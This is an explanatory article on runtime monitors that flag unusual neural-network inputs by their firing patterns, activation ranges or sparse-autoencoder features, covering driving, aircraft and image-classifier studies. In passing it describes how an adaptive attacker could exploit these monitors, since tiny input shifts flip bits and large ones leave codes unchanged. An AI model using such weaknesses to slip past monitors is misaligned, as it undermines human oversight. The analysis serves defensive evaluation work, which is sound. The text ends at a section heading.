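# Firing patterns as input signatures for detecting anomalies and misuse in neural networks

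## Firing patterns, linear regions and how a detector is judged

A neural network computes its output in layers, each made of many small units. For a given input, each unit outputs a single number, called its activation. In many networks, a large share of the units output zero for any one input, and which units do so changes from input to input. Recording a one for each unit with a nonzero output and a zero for each of the others gives a string of bits called a firing pattern, which works much like a fingerprint of the input.

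Firing patterns take little storage and are quick to compare, so they are attractive for monitoring a network in use. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed storing the patterns that a network's training images produce and raising a warning when a new image produces a pattern unlike any of them. Researchers have since tried related ideas for detecting adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong), backdoors (planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger) and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse).

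One bit is a very poor record of an activation, since 0.01 and 900 both become a one. How much this loss of information matters depends partly on the geometry of the network, which a very small example can show in full.

### A network with three units

The classic unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Cheng and colleagues assign the unit a one if its output is greater than zero and a zero otherwise.

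For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three ReLU units, which compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is the sum of the three activations. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so all three units are on, the code is 111 and the output is 1.8. For the input (0.2, 0.3), x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −0.5, so the third unit's activation is zero, the code is 110 and the output is 0.5.

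The code settles which formula the network applies. A unit that is on passes its sum through unchanged and a unit that is off contributes nothing, so among inputs with the same code the output is a linear function of the input (strictly an affine one, since it may include a constant). With code 110 the function is x₁ + x₂. With code 111 it is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ + x₂ − 1), or 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. The full list is short:

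| Code | Inputs that produce it | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ |
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 001 | none | none |

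Three bits allow eight codes, but only seven can occur, because the code 001 would need two numbers that are both zero or negative but add up to more than one. Each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions.

Each piece is a linear region: the set of inputs that share one firing pattern. Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write a network of this type as

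f(x) = Σ 1{x ∈ ω} (A_ω x + B_ω),

where the sum runs over the regions ω and the indicator 1{x ∈ ω} equals one only for the region that contains x. Finding the output then amounts to looking up the region and applying that region's matrix A_ω and constant B_ω. Networks with several layers obey the same formula, though the boundaries that later layers add can bend where they meet the boundaries of earlier ones.

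"Linear region" has no single agreed definition, and *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists six. Some authors call the set of inputs that share a code an "activation region" and keep "linear region" for a piece on which the function differs from those on neighbouring pieces. The two kinds of region can differ because many codes give the same constant output when a whole later layer is off. In the three-unit network they are the same, since all seven functions are different. The distinction matters little to a detector that only compares codes.

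A code does not record the size of the activations. In the same network, the input (5, 5) produces activations of 5, 5 and 9, and its code is 111, the same as for (0.8, 0.6). The usual measure of difference between two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. Here it is zero, although the two points are about six units apart and their outputs are 19 and 1.8. By contrast, (0.50, 0.49) and (0.50, 0.51) are only 0.02 apart and have outputs of 0.99 and 1.02, but they lie on either side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, so their codes are 110 and 111. A large change in the input can therefore leave the code unchanged, and a tiny change can flip a bit. Both facts are useful to an adaptive attacker, meaning someone who knows the detector and designs inputs to pass it.

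### How many patterns a trained network uses

A firing pattern that has never occurred before is evidence of an anomaly only if normal inputs rarely produce new patterns. If a network spread its normal inputs over an enormous number of patterns, almost every input would produce a new one, and an operator could not use novelty to tell anomalous inputs from normal ones.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, investigated how many regions real networks have. For a single layer of m units and n inputs, with the boundaries in general position, a classical result gives the number of regions as the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n. Three units and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the table. The maximum grows steeply with depth. In a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the first layer can cut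 the plane into at most 529 pieces, and each later layer can cut each existing piece into at most 529, which allows up to about 148 million regions. Without geometric constraints, the network's 96 units, at one bit each, would allow about 8 × 10²⁸ codes.

The networks that Hanin and Rolnick measured had far fewer regions than this. Before training, a network of that shape had about 4,608 regions, or 96²/2, roughly what a single layer of 96 units would have. They then trained it to memorise random labels on random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help, but the count rose only by a small factor. They argue that a network gains many regions only if a typical unit switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a path. That requires very large or carefully coordinated gradients, which ordinary training does not easily produce. *Optimization with Region-Reduced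 ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that trained networks typically do not reach the theoretical bounds.

This result supports detection less than it may appear to. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines and in two dimensions, including on flat slices through the space of handwritten-digit images. Their theorem limits the average number of regions in a given volume to (TN)ⁿ/n!, for N units, n inputs and a constant T that depends on the gradients and biases, but only when there are at least as many units as inputs. With fewer units, the bound is 2ᴺ, the number of possible codes. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the theorem rules out no codes for a 96-unit network. Even so, *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) cites the finding as part of the inspiration for its detector of out-of-distribution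 inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. Counting regions cannot show whether such inputs produce unfamiliar codes, so this has to be tested empirically.

### Units with no exact "off"

All of this relies on ReLU's hard zero, which most current language models do not have. Their feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and do much of the computation, mostly use a gated unit called SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models. In the formula it gives, each unit computes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the two results.

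SiLU(z) equals z divided by (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive z it is close to z, the value ReLU gives. For negative z it is small but not zero; for example, SiLU(−1) is about −0.27 and SiLU(−5) about −0.03. The product in a SwiGLU unit is therefore exactly zero only when one of its two factors is, which almost never happens in practice. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, the Upstage Solar Team (2026) compared their model with gpt-oss-120b, Qwen-3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that SiLU was the only component all five shared.

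Ge (2026), in *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers*, trained a language model with 1.03 billion parameters that uses SwiGLU and squared-ReLU units side by side. (Squared ReLU squares the output of ReLU, so it keeps ReLU's exact zeros.) Over the validation text, 85.75% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with almost none of the SwiGLU activations. Both kinds of unit were in the same model and had the same training data, so the difference comes from the formula. A few recent models do have exact zeros. For example, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that uses squared ReLU in its expert layers.

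For everything else, someone has to choose a threshold. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a rule they call top-p, which keeps the largest activations by absolute value until they account for a fraction p of the layer's total magnitude, and treats the rest as off. Suppose a layer has activations of 3, −1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total magnitude of 5. With p = 0.8, the first two units are enough and the code is 11000. Raising p to 0.9 brings in the third unit, so the same input gets the code 11100.

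Szatkowski and colleagues studied how much computation a model can skip before its accuracy suffers. A cut-off that preserves accuracy need not separate good inputs from bad ones, so the threshold becomes another setting to tune. SwiGLU layers also lack the link with linear regions because they curve everywhere. A thresholded code therefore describes what the layer does only approximately, whereas a ReLU code identifies the exact function.

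### Sparse autoencoders and firing sets

Another way to get exact zeros is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the first network's activations by combining a few active features out of a very large number. Part of the motivation is that single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, whereas the features of a good autoencoder tend to have one recognisable meaning each.

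Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard equations. For a vector x of activations from the language model, the encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc),

and the decoder tries to recover x from the result:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The W's are learned weight matrices and the b's are learned constants. The vector z has one entry per feature, usually far more than x has. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher picks its weight, λ.

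Gao and colleagues used a more direct method, the top-k rule. The encoder computes its scores, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, which makes the second penalty unnecessary. With k = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.1, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.8, it keeps only the first and third features. The researchers scaled this up to an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4. About 7% of those features were "dead", meaning they had stopped firing and carried no information, though they still took up places in the code. In some of their other runs, which had no countermeasures, the share reached 90%.

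The firing set of an input is the set of features that are not zero for it, which in the small example are the first and third. It is the firing pattern in another notation, convenient when nearly all the bits are zeros. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) defines its top-k code through this set of kept features. Under the top-k rule, the number of active features is practically the same for every input, so a detector can learn only from which features fire. Small differences can decide which ones do. In the example above, the fifth feature missed the set by 0.1, and a slight shift in the activations could put it in the set in place of the first.

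Hamming distance is an awkward measure for such sparse sets. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 15 fire for each input. Two inputs with no active feature in common still agree on more than 99.8% of positions, because almost everything is off in both. The usual alternative is the Jaccard overlap, which ignores features that are off in both inputs:

J(A, B) = (number of features in both A and B) / (number of features in A or B or both).

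If one text activates features 3, 17, 204 and 951 and another activates 3, 17, 88 and 951, they share three of five distinct features, so J = 0.6.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) recorded the firing set at the last token of 300 sentences in Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google, using autoencoders of the size just described with 10 to 20 features active on average. The mean overlap was 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between English and Russian sentences with unrelated content. For sets of 15 features, an overlap of 0.63 means that about 11 or 12 are shared. The firing set therefore carries meaning, even across languages, but harmless rewording replaces around a quarter of it. Any detector that looks for a familiar set has to tolerate at least that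 much change.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared the Jaccard overlap of firing sets with the cosine similarity of the original activation vectors, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The two measures correlated strongly across the autoencoders in the study, but neither predicted well how typical of a category people judge a thing to be. This suggests that the firing set keeps much of the geometry of the activations but adds little useful information of its own, at least for predicting those judgments.

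### Detectors that read the values

The natural rivals of a firing-pattern detector are continuous-activation detectors, which read the activation values themselves. Four of them come up again and again.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation vector a lies from the average μ of normal activations, scaled by how much normal activations vary in each direction. The formula is √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary singly and together. If normal activations vary by about 1 in one direction and by about 0.1 in another, independent direction, a deviation of 1 counts as 1 in the first and as 10 in the second. Detectors for image classifiers commonly compute a separate average for each class and use the distance to the closest one.

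A nearest-neighbour detector requires no assumption about the shape of the normal data. It stores the activation vectors of many normal inputs and scores a new input by its distance to the closest stored vector, or to the k-th closest. If it stores firing patterns instead of activation vectors and uses Hamming distance, it is a pattern monitor of the type that Cheng and colleagues proposed.

The energy score uses only the final layer of a classifier, which outputs one number, a logit, for each class. The energy is −log Σ exp(logit), summed over classes. Logits of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −8.0, and logits of 1, 1 and 0 give about −1.9. The second energy is higher because no class received strong support, which the detector treats as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

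A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to recognise a given property of the input. It learns a constant and a weight for each activation, then turns the weighted sum plus the constant into a probability. Gao and colleagues trained each probe on a single autoencoder feature to check whether their autoencoders had learned known concepts such as sentiment.

The probe is supervised, so someone must first collect and label examples of bad inputs. The other three methods (Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and the energy score) are anomaly detectors, which need only normal data and flag whatever departs from it. An anomaly detector may catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it will also flag a harmless request in a rare language, and it has no basis for flagging a harmful request in ordinary prose. A supervised detector is trained to detect the harm itself,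 but it can miss harm that looks unlike its examples.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this second weakness on a related problem, telling machine-written text from human text. A language model that they fine-tuned for the task caught 98.9% of machine-written texts similar to its training data, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 53.2% on a test set from other sources. A simple classifier on sparse autoencoder features, with the language model left unchanged, caught 84.0% on the similar texts and 81.8% on the other test set. That classifier uses how strongly each feature fires, so it belongs with the continuous-activation detectors even though its features are sparse.

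The two approaches sometimes overlap in practice. Olber and colleagues store patterns from normal images only, but they set the alarm threshold using a sample of abnormal images. They then test the detector on a third collection, different from both, to avoid judging the threshold on the data used to set it.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score and let the user choose the threshold. The most common measure of their quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a detector scores inputs by Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern, and four normal images score 0, 1, 1 and 2 while two abnormal ones score 1 and 3. The abnormal image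 with score 3 scores higher than all four normal images, which gives four points. The one with score 1 scores higher than one normal image and ties with two, which gives two points. The total is six points from eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would use. FPR95 uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, and measures the share of abnormal inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. The name, short for false positive rate at 95%, is confusing because it treats "normal" as the positive class, which makes a "false positive" an abnormal input that the detector accepts. An FPR95 of 20% means that the detector catches 80% of abnormal inputs while raising false alarms on 5% of normal ones.

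A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the thresholds that matter. Dugan and colleagues tested Binoculars, an off-the-shelf detector of machine-written text, on academic peer reviews written by GPT-4o. Its AUROC was 0.957, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 34.5% of the machine-written reviews. On reviews written by Llama 3.1 70B, its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.999, but it caught 99.1% at the same false-alarm rate.

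Low false-alarm rates matter because misuse is rare. If one request in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 requests include 100 bad ones, and a detector that catches 95% of them flags 95. Suppose it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless requests. Its FPR95 is then 5%, which is very good by the standards of the research literature, but it raises 4,995 false alarms, and reviewers would find that only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% with the same detection rate, there would be about 100 false alarms, and about 49% of all alarms would be real.

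## A monitor that stores training patterns, built for driving

Cheng and colleagues designed their monitor for highly automated driving, where a network can misclassify something absent from its training data with high confidence. In their example, the network labels a scooter as a car. The output may look the same as it would for a real car, but the scooter may activate a combination of units that no car in the training data activated. The monitor checks for such new combinations.

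### Building the stored set

After training, the developers run the training images through the network again and record the firing pattern of one layer near the output, where units tend to respond to high-level features. For each class, they store a separate set of patterns, using only patterns from images that the network classified correctly. If the network labels a new image as a stop sign, the monitor looks for the image's pattern in the stop-sign set and raises an alarm if it is missing.

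With exact matching, flipping a single bit in a stored pattern can make it count as new. Cheng and colleagues therefore enlarge each set to include every pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a stored one. They call the enlarged set the γ-comfort zone and build it in rounds. Each round adds every pattern that differs by one bit from a pattern already in the zone.

The paper's example starts with a set containing one pattern, 001. Letting each bit vary in turn gives -01, 0-1 and 00-, where the dash stands for either value. Together these cover 001 and its three neighbours, 101, 011 and 000. A second round would add all the remaining patterns except 110, which differs from 001 in all three places. With longer patterns, the zone covers a much smaller share of the possible patterns. A 40-bit pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2, so at γ = 2 it contributes at most 821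 patterns out of about 1.1 trillion.

Thousands of training images with up to 821 patterns each still make a long list, so the monitor stores the patterns as a binary decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks one bit at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". For the enlarged set {000, 001, 011, 101}, the diagram starts by checking the first two bits. A pattern that starts with 00 is in the set and one that starts with 11 is not, whatever the third bit is. A pattern that starts with 01 or 10 is in the set only if the third bit is 1, so both routes lead to the same final check. Skipping irrelevant bits and sharing checks can compress a very large set into a small diagram. A lookup needs at most one check per unit, however many patterns the diagram holds.

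The compression works only if the set is regular enough. The size of the diagram also depends on the order in which it checks the bits, and finding the best order is NP-complete, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. The 2018 paper gives a practical limit of around 200 units.

For larger layers, the developers have to choose which units to monitor. Cheng and colleagues rank them by gradient. For a class c and a unit i, they compute ∂n_c/∂n_i, the rate at which the network's output for the class changes with the unit's activation, and keep the units with the largest absolute values. In the last layer before a plain linear output, this derivative is the weight that connects the unit to the class. If three units have weights of 2.1, −0.05 and −1.7 for "stop sign", the monitor would keep the first and third,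 and the second could take any value without raising an alarm. This makes the diagram manageable, but an unfamiliar object might mainly affect units with little influence on the class the network picked.

### How many errors the alarms caught

The first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The monitor covered all 40 units of the network's last hidden layer, and the network misread 1.19% of the validation images. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them.

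| γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms that were real errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

At γ = 0, the strictest setting, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of images, and 10.70% of those alarms were real errors, so it caught errors on 0.82% of all images (7.66% × 10.70%). The network's error rate was 1.19%, so the monitor caught 69% of the errors. The same calculation gives 16% at γ = 2, the most tolerant setting. For 10,000 validation images, these rates correspond to 119 errors, of which the monitor caught 82 with 766 alarms at γ = 0 and 19 with 60 alarms at γ = 2.

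Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at γ = 2 the monitor raises no alarm 99.4% of the time and that nearly a third of its alarms are justified. An image that raises an alarm is about 27 times as likely as an average image to be misclassified. But 100 of the 119 errors raise no alarm. That number matters most if the monitor is meant to guard against wrong decisions, and the columns in the paper do not show it directly.

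A rough estimate from the counts gives an AUROC of about 0.82 for separating errors from correct decisions, if each image's score is its Hamming distance to the nearest stored pattern of the class the network chose. The AUROC is not higher mostly because 37 errors have a distance of zero. Each of these misread digits produced the same 40 bits as a correctly classified training image of the class the network wrongly chose. No choice of γ can catch them, though a detector that uses the activation values might.

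The comfort zone is also strikingly small. With about 6,000 training images per digit, the zone for one digit at γ = 2 contains at most about 5 million patterns, or roughly 0.0005% of those possible with 40 bits. Still, 84% of the misclassified images produce patterns inside the zone of the wrong digit. When this network misreads a digit, it usually processes the image much as it would a normal example of the other digit.

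The second test used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes. The researchers built a monitor for the stop sign only, covering a quarter of the 84 units in the layer. As γ rose from 0 to 3, the share of images that raised an alarm fell from 32.92% to 15.0%, 7.08% and 4.58%. The share of alarms that were real errors rose from 10.13% to 19.44%, 41.17% and 54.54%. The network's error rate of 3.27% covers all the classes, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of the stop-sign errors the monitor caught.

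These percentages look better than the ones for digits, but they probably rest on very few images. They all fit a sample of 240 images, with 79, 36, 17 and 11 alarms, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 caught real errors. If these counts are right, raising γ to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms while losing only two of the eight errors caught, and the 54.54% figure is six alarms out of eleven.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the method to a motorway driving system that identifies the car directly ahead. One part of the system detects vehicles, another detects lanes, and a small neural network uses their outputs to choose that car or report that there is none. The paper describes this case but gives no results for it, so the evidence for a monitor aimed at driving comes from tests on digits and stop signs.

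### What an alarm proves

The researchers argue that, unlike statistical detectors, their monitor offers a "sure guarantee" that any pattern it reports as unseen did not occur in training. They expect this to make certification easier, because road conditions will differ from any test set, which undermines claims about probabilities.

An alarm guarantees only that, on the units the monitor covers, no correctly classified training image of the chosen class had a pattern within distance γ. Any exact list of past cases would give the same guarantee. An alarm does not prove that the decision is wrong, and at γ = 2 the network had read the digit correctly in 41 of the 60 alarms. A driver would care more that an alarm means trouble about a third of the time, but this claim is statistical. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it assumes no change in the data between validation and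 operation. Their choice of γ rests on the same assumption, because they raise γ on validation data until alarms tend to coincide with errors. If conditions change, the guarantee still holds, but the link between alarms and errors that makes the monitor useful may not.

Silence proves even less. It shows that the pattern resembles a stored one, but the 100 silent errors did too.

### Storing ranges instead of bits

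Two groups of researchers independently developed an alternative that stores each unit's lowest and highest activation on the training data and raises an alarm if a new activation falls outside that range. Together, these ranges form a box in the space of activations.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used the box in a safety proof. They studied a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint directly from camera images, and they wanted to prove, for example, that it never outputs a waypoint that would steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. Proving this for every possible image is infeasible, partly because the proof would have to cover noise that no camera would record. The researchers instead started from a layer near the output and proved that no combination of activations inside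 the box leads to such a waypoint. The monitor checks during operation that the activations stay inside the box, and the proof applies as long as it raises no alarm.

On/off bits would give such a proof weaker constraints, since a one sets no upper limit on the activation. The proof also relies on a second, smaller network to recognise that the road bends to the right, and the guarantee does not cover bends that this network misses. The researchers could not prove the stronger property that the main network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend. They found that boxes were often too loose, and sometimes also stored the range of the difference between neighbouring units.

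A box records the range of each unit's activation but not which units fire together, so it can accept combinations that never occurred in training. Suppose that two training images produce activations of (0, 5) and (4, 0) in a pair of units. The box then runs from 0 to 4 in the first unit and from 0 to 5 in the second, so it accepts (4, 5). A pattern monitor that stores only 01 and 10 rejects this input at γ = 0, because its pattern is 11. However, the pattern monitor accepts (0, 500), because the pattern 01 is stored and bits don't record how strongly a unit fires. The box rejects that input because 500 is far outside the second unit's range.

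*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) reduced the first problem by sorting each class's activations into clusters and drawing a separate box around each cluster. In the example, each of the two training images could get its own box, and (4, 5) would be outside both. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) developed a measure of how tightly such boxes fit, to help choose the number of clusters. It also built monitors from both the correct and incorrect decisions of the network.

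Boxes also scale better, since they need two numbers per unit, and they work with any activation function, not only ReLU. Henzinger and colleagues tried the decision-diagram monitor on the same two network designs that the 2018 paper used. With all 84 units of the traffic-sign design, it ran out of memory on a machine with 8 GB. With the 40 units of the digit network, it took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 images. The box monitor took 8 and 2 seconds, even though it covered four layers instead of one. The 8 seconds exclude clustering, which took another 159 seconds on average, so the box monitor's clearer advantages are in memory and speed during use.

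Henzinger and colleagues also give a stronger guarantee than the 2018 paper, but only for a monitor that has converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge its boxes. An alarm from a converged monitor proves that the input does not belong to the class the network chose. But nobody can establish from a finite set of images that every future stop sign will fall inside the boxes. In their experiments, they simulated convergence by building the boxes from the test images too, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. They acknowledge that an activation inside a box may still come from an input of another class.

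### Building small changes into the stored set

Cheng, one of the inventors of the pattern monitor, tried such monitors on a physical test track and found that small changes in the light during the day were enough to cause false alarms. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that false alarms could reach rates such as 1%, which he considers unacceptable for driving. At ten images per second, that would be 360 false alarms an hour.

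His remedy is to store the pattern of each training image along with every pattern that slightly altered versions of it could produce. The developer picks a maximum change Δ and chooses whether to apply it to the input or an early layer. A standard verification method then computes a lower and an upper bound for each monitored unit. If both bounds are above the threshold, the monitor stores a one. If neither is, it stores a zero. If only the upper bound is above the threshold, it stores a dash, meaning that the bit can take either value.

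In the three-unit network from the previous section, for example, if (0.50, 0.49), with the pattern 110, is a training input and Δ is 0.02, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 1, which decides the third bit, can lie anywhere between −0.05 and 0.03. The first two units stay on. The monitor therefore stores 11-, and the nearby input (0.50, 0.51), with the pattern 111, raises no alarm. A decision diagram handles dashes easily because it skips those bits.

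Cheng shows that, with this change, an alarm means every training input differs from the new input by more than Δ in at least one dimension, measured at the chosen layer. The alarm therefore gives information about the input itself, or at least its early features, rather than only about a string of bits.

In the track experiment, where a network computed waypoints from camera images, the best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images. The robust version cut this to 0.125%. At ten images per second, false alarms would fall from about 223 an hour to 45. Cheng writes that the monitor remained about as good at detecting darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, but he gives no detection rates.

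The dashes enlarge the stored set, because each one doubles the number of patterns that a training image contributes. The bounds can also be wider than the true range of activations, which produces more dashes than necessary. Some of the monitors in the experiment raised no false alarms but hardly any warnings either. If Δ applies to the input and all training images share one stored set, as in Cheng's formulation, the guarantee also rules out an alarm for any alteration of a training image by Δ or less, including an attacker's.

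The paper also proposes using two bits per unit, which divide its activations into four ranges. This is a compromise between on/off patterns and boxes, and includes both as special cases. The 2023 review notes that Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart the ranges are. If the ranges are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

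### Use in cars and aircraft

Cheng helped start this field, and in a 2023 review, Cheng and colleagues conclude that it still has no rigorous method for designing and validating such detectors. One of their criticisms is that detectors rely on convenient assumptions, such as that a unit's activations follow a bell curve. If they do, 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and an alarm set there would go off falsely 0.3% of the time. Without that assumption, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 11.1%. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) raises a different difficulty. A developer might approve a driving system only for Munich, but a standard detector would be unlikely to flag an image from another German city.

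Recent tests in more realistic settings have not removed these doubts. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added a box monitor to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The monitor correctly rejected 4.0% of all images and wrongly rejected 6.6%, so it caught about a fifth of the errors, and most of its alarms were false. The digit monitor at γ = 2 caught a similar share of errors but raised false alarms on only 0.4% of correctly classified images, compared with about 8% for the runway monitor.

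The researchers then corrupted the images. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them, and the box monitor caught fewer than 6% of these errors. This may be partly because the monitor examines the features of each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when the network detects none. A much simpler check of brightness, saturation and two other image properties caught every error under this noise, but only because it rejected every image. On the uncorrupted images, combining the box monitor with this check and a check of the aircraft's position and attitude halved the rate of undetected errors to 10.5%, but also rejected another 31.1% of images on which the network was right. Dario and colleagues judge that, with these monitors, the system is available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

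Needless alarms cause similar problems in a car. They switch off driving functions and repeatedly force the driver to take over, according to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests monitors that do not read activations.

Recording activation values instead of bits does not solve the problem by itself. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that warns when a car's laser-based detector has missed a vehicle or pedestrian in the path ahead. It computes five statistics of the activations in each channel of the detector, such as the mean and the maximum, and tracks them over four successive frames. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used a single frame. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it raised false alarms on 75.9% of the others. Missed objects are harder to detect than misread digits,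 so these figures are of little use for comparing bits with values. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggested in 2018 that a car could use their monitor's alarms to decide how far to trust its camera network when combining it with other sensors.

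## Recognising unfamiliar images: binary patterns and sparse features

The decision-diagram monitor could handle about 200 units, which is too few for a modern image classifier. Olber and colleagues got around this limit by replacing the diagram with a plain list of the training patterns. Their detector, NAP (for "neuron activation patterns"), compares each new image's pattern with every pattern on the list. The driving monitor was meant to detect wrong decisions, whereas NAP is meant to detect images from outside the training distribution, such as a photograph of a frog given to a network trained only on handwritten digits.

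### From channels to bits

Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that shows where the filter responded. One layer of VGG-16, an older but still common network, has 512 channels of 28 by 28 positions. Using one bit for each position in each channel would give a pattern of 401,408 bits, and moving the object slightly could flip many of them.

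Olber and colleagues therefore keep only the largest activation in each channel (max pooling), which leaves 512 numbers. A channel then gets a one if its number is above a chosen percentile p and a zero otherwise. For example, if five channels have maxima of 4.1, 0.3, 2.2, 0 and 1.5, and p = 60, only the top two pass, so the code is 10100 and the last channel gets a zero even though it fired.

The paper's text and formula define the percentile differently. The text calculates it over the values in a single pattern, as in this example, so every image has the same number of ones. The formula calculates it over a dataset, separately for each channel, so the number of ones can vary. Either way, a one means that a channel responded strongly, not merely that it was on. NAP's patterns therefore do not identify linear regions, although Olber and colleagues present the method as an analysis of ReLU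 patterns.

*Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* also offers a theoretical reason to expect bits to be enough. It proves that when a ReLU unit is off for an image, training on that image leaves the unit's incoming weights unchanged, and infers that binary patterns may represent familiar images sufficiently well. The proof is correct, but it does not support this inference. The same derivation shows that when a unit is on, each incoming weight changes in proportion to the activation that arrives through it, so magnitudes matter for exactly the units that training changes. The proof also concerns a threshold of zero, which NAP does not use.

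A new image's score is its Hamming distance to the nearest training pattern. The patterns for 50,000 training images and 512 channels take up 3.2 megabytes, while the same values stored as 32-bit numbers would take up 102 megabytes. The search covers training images of all classes, whereas the driving monitor searched only the class the network had chosen.

No single layer worked best everywhere, so NAP combines several. It ranks the layers by how well each one separates normal images from a sample of abnormal ones and keeps the best three, five, seven or nine. One version adds up how far each layer's distance is above or below its threshold, after rescaling, and the other takes a majority vote across the layers.

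### Why the test needs a third dataset

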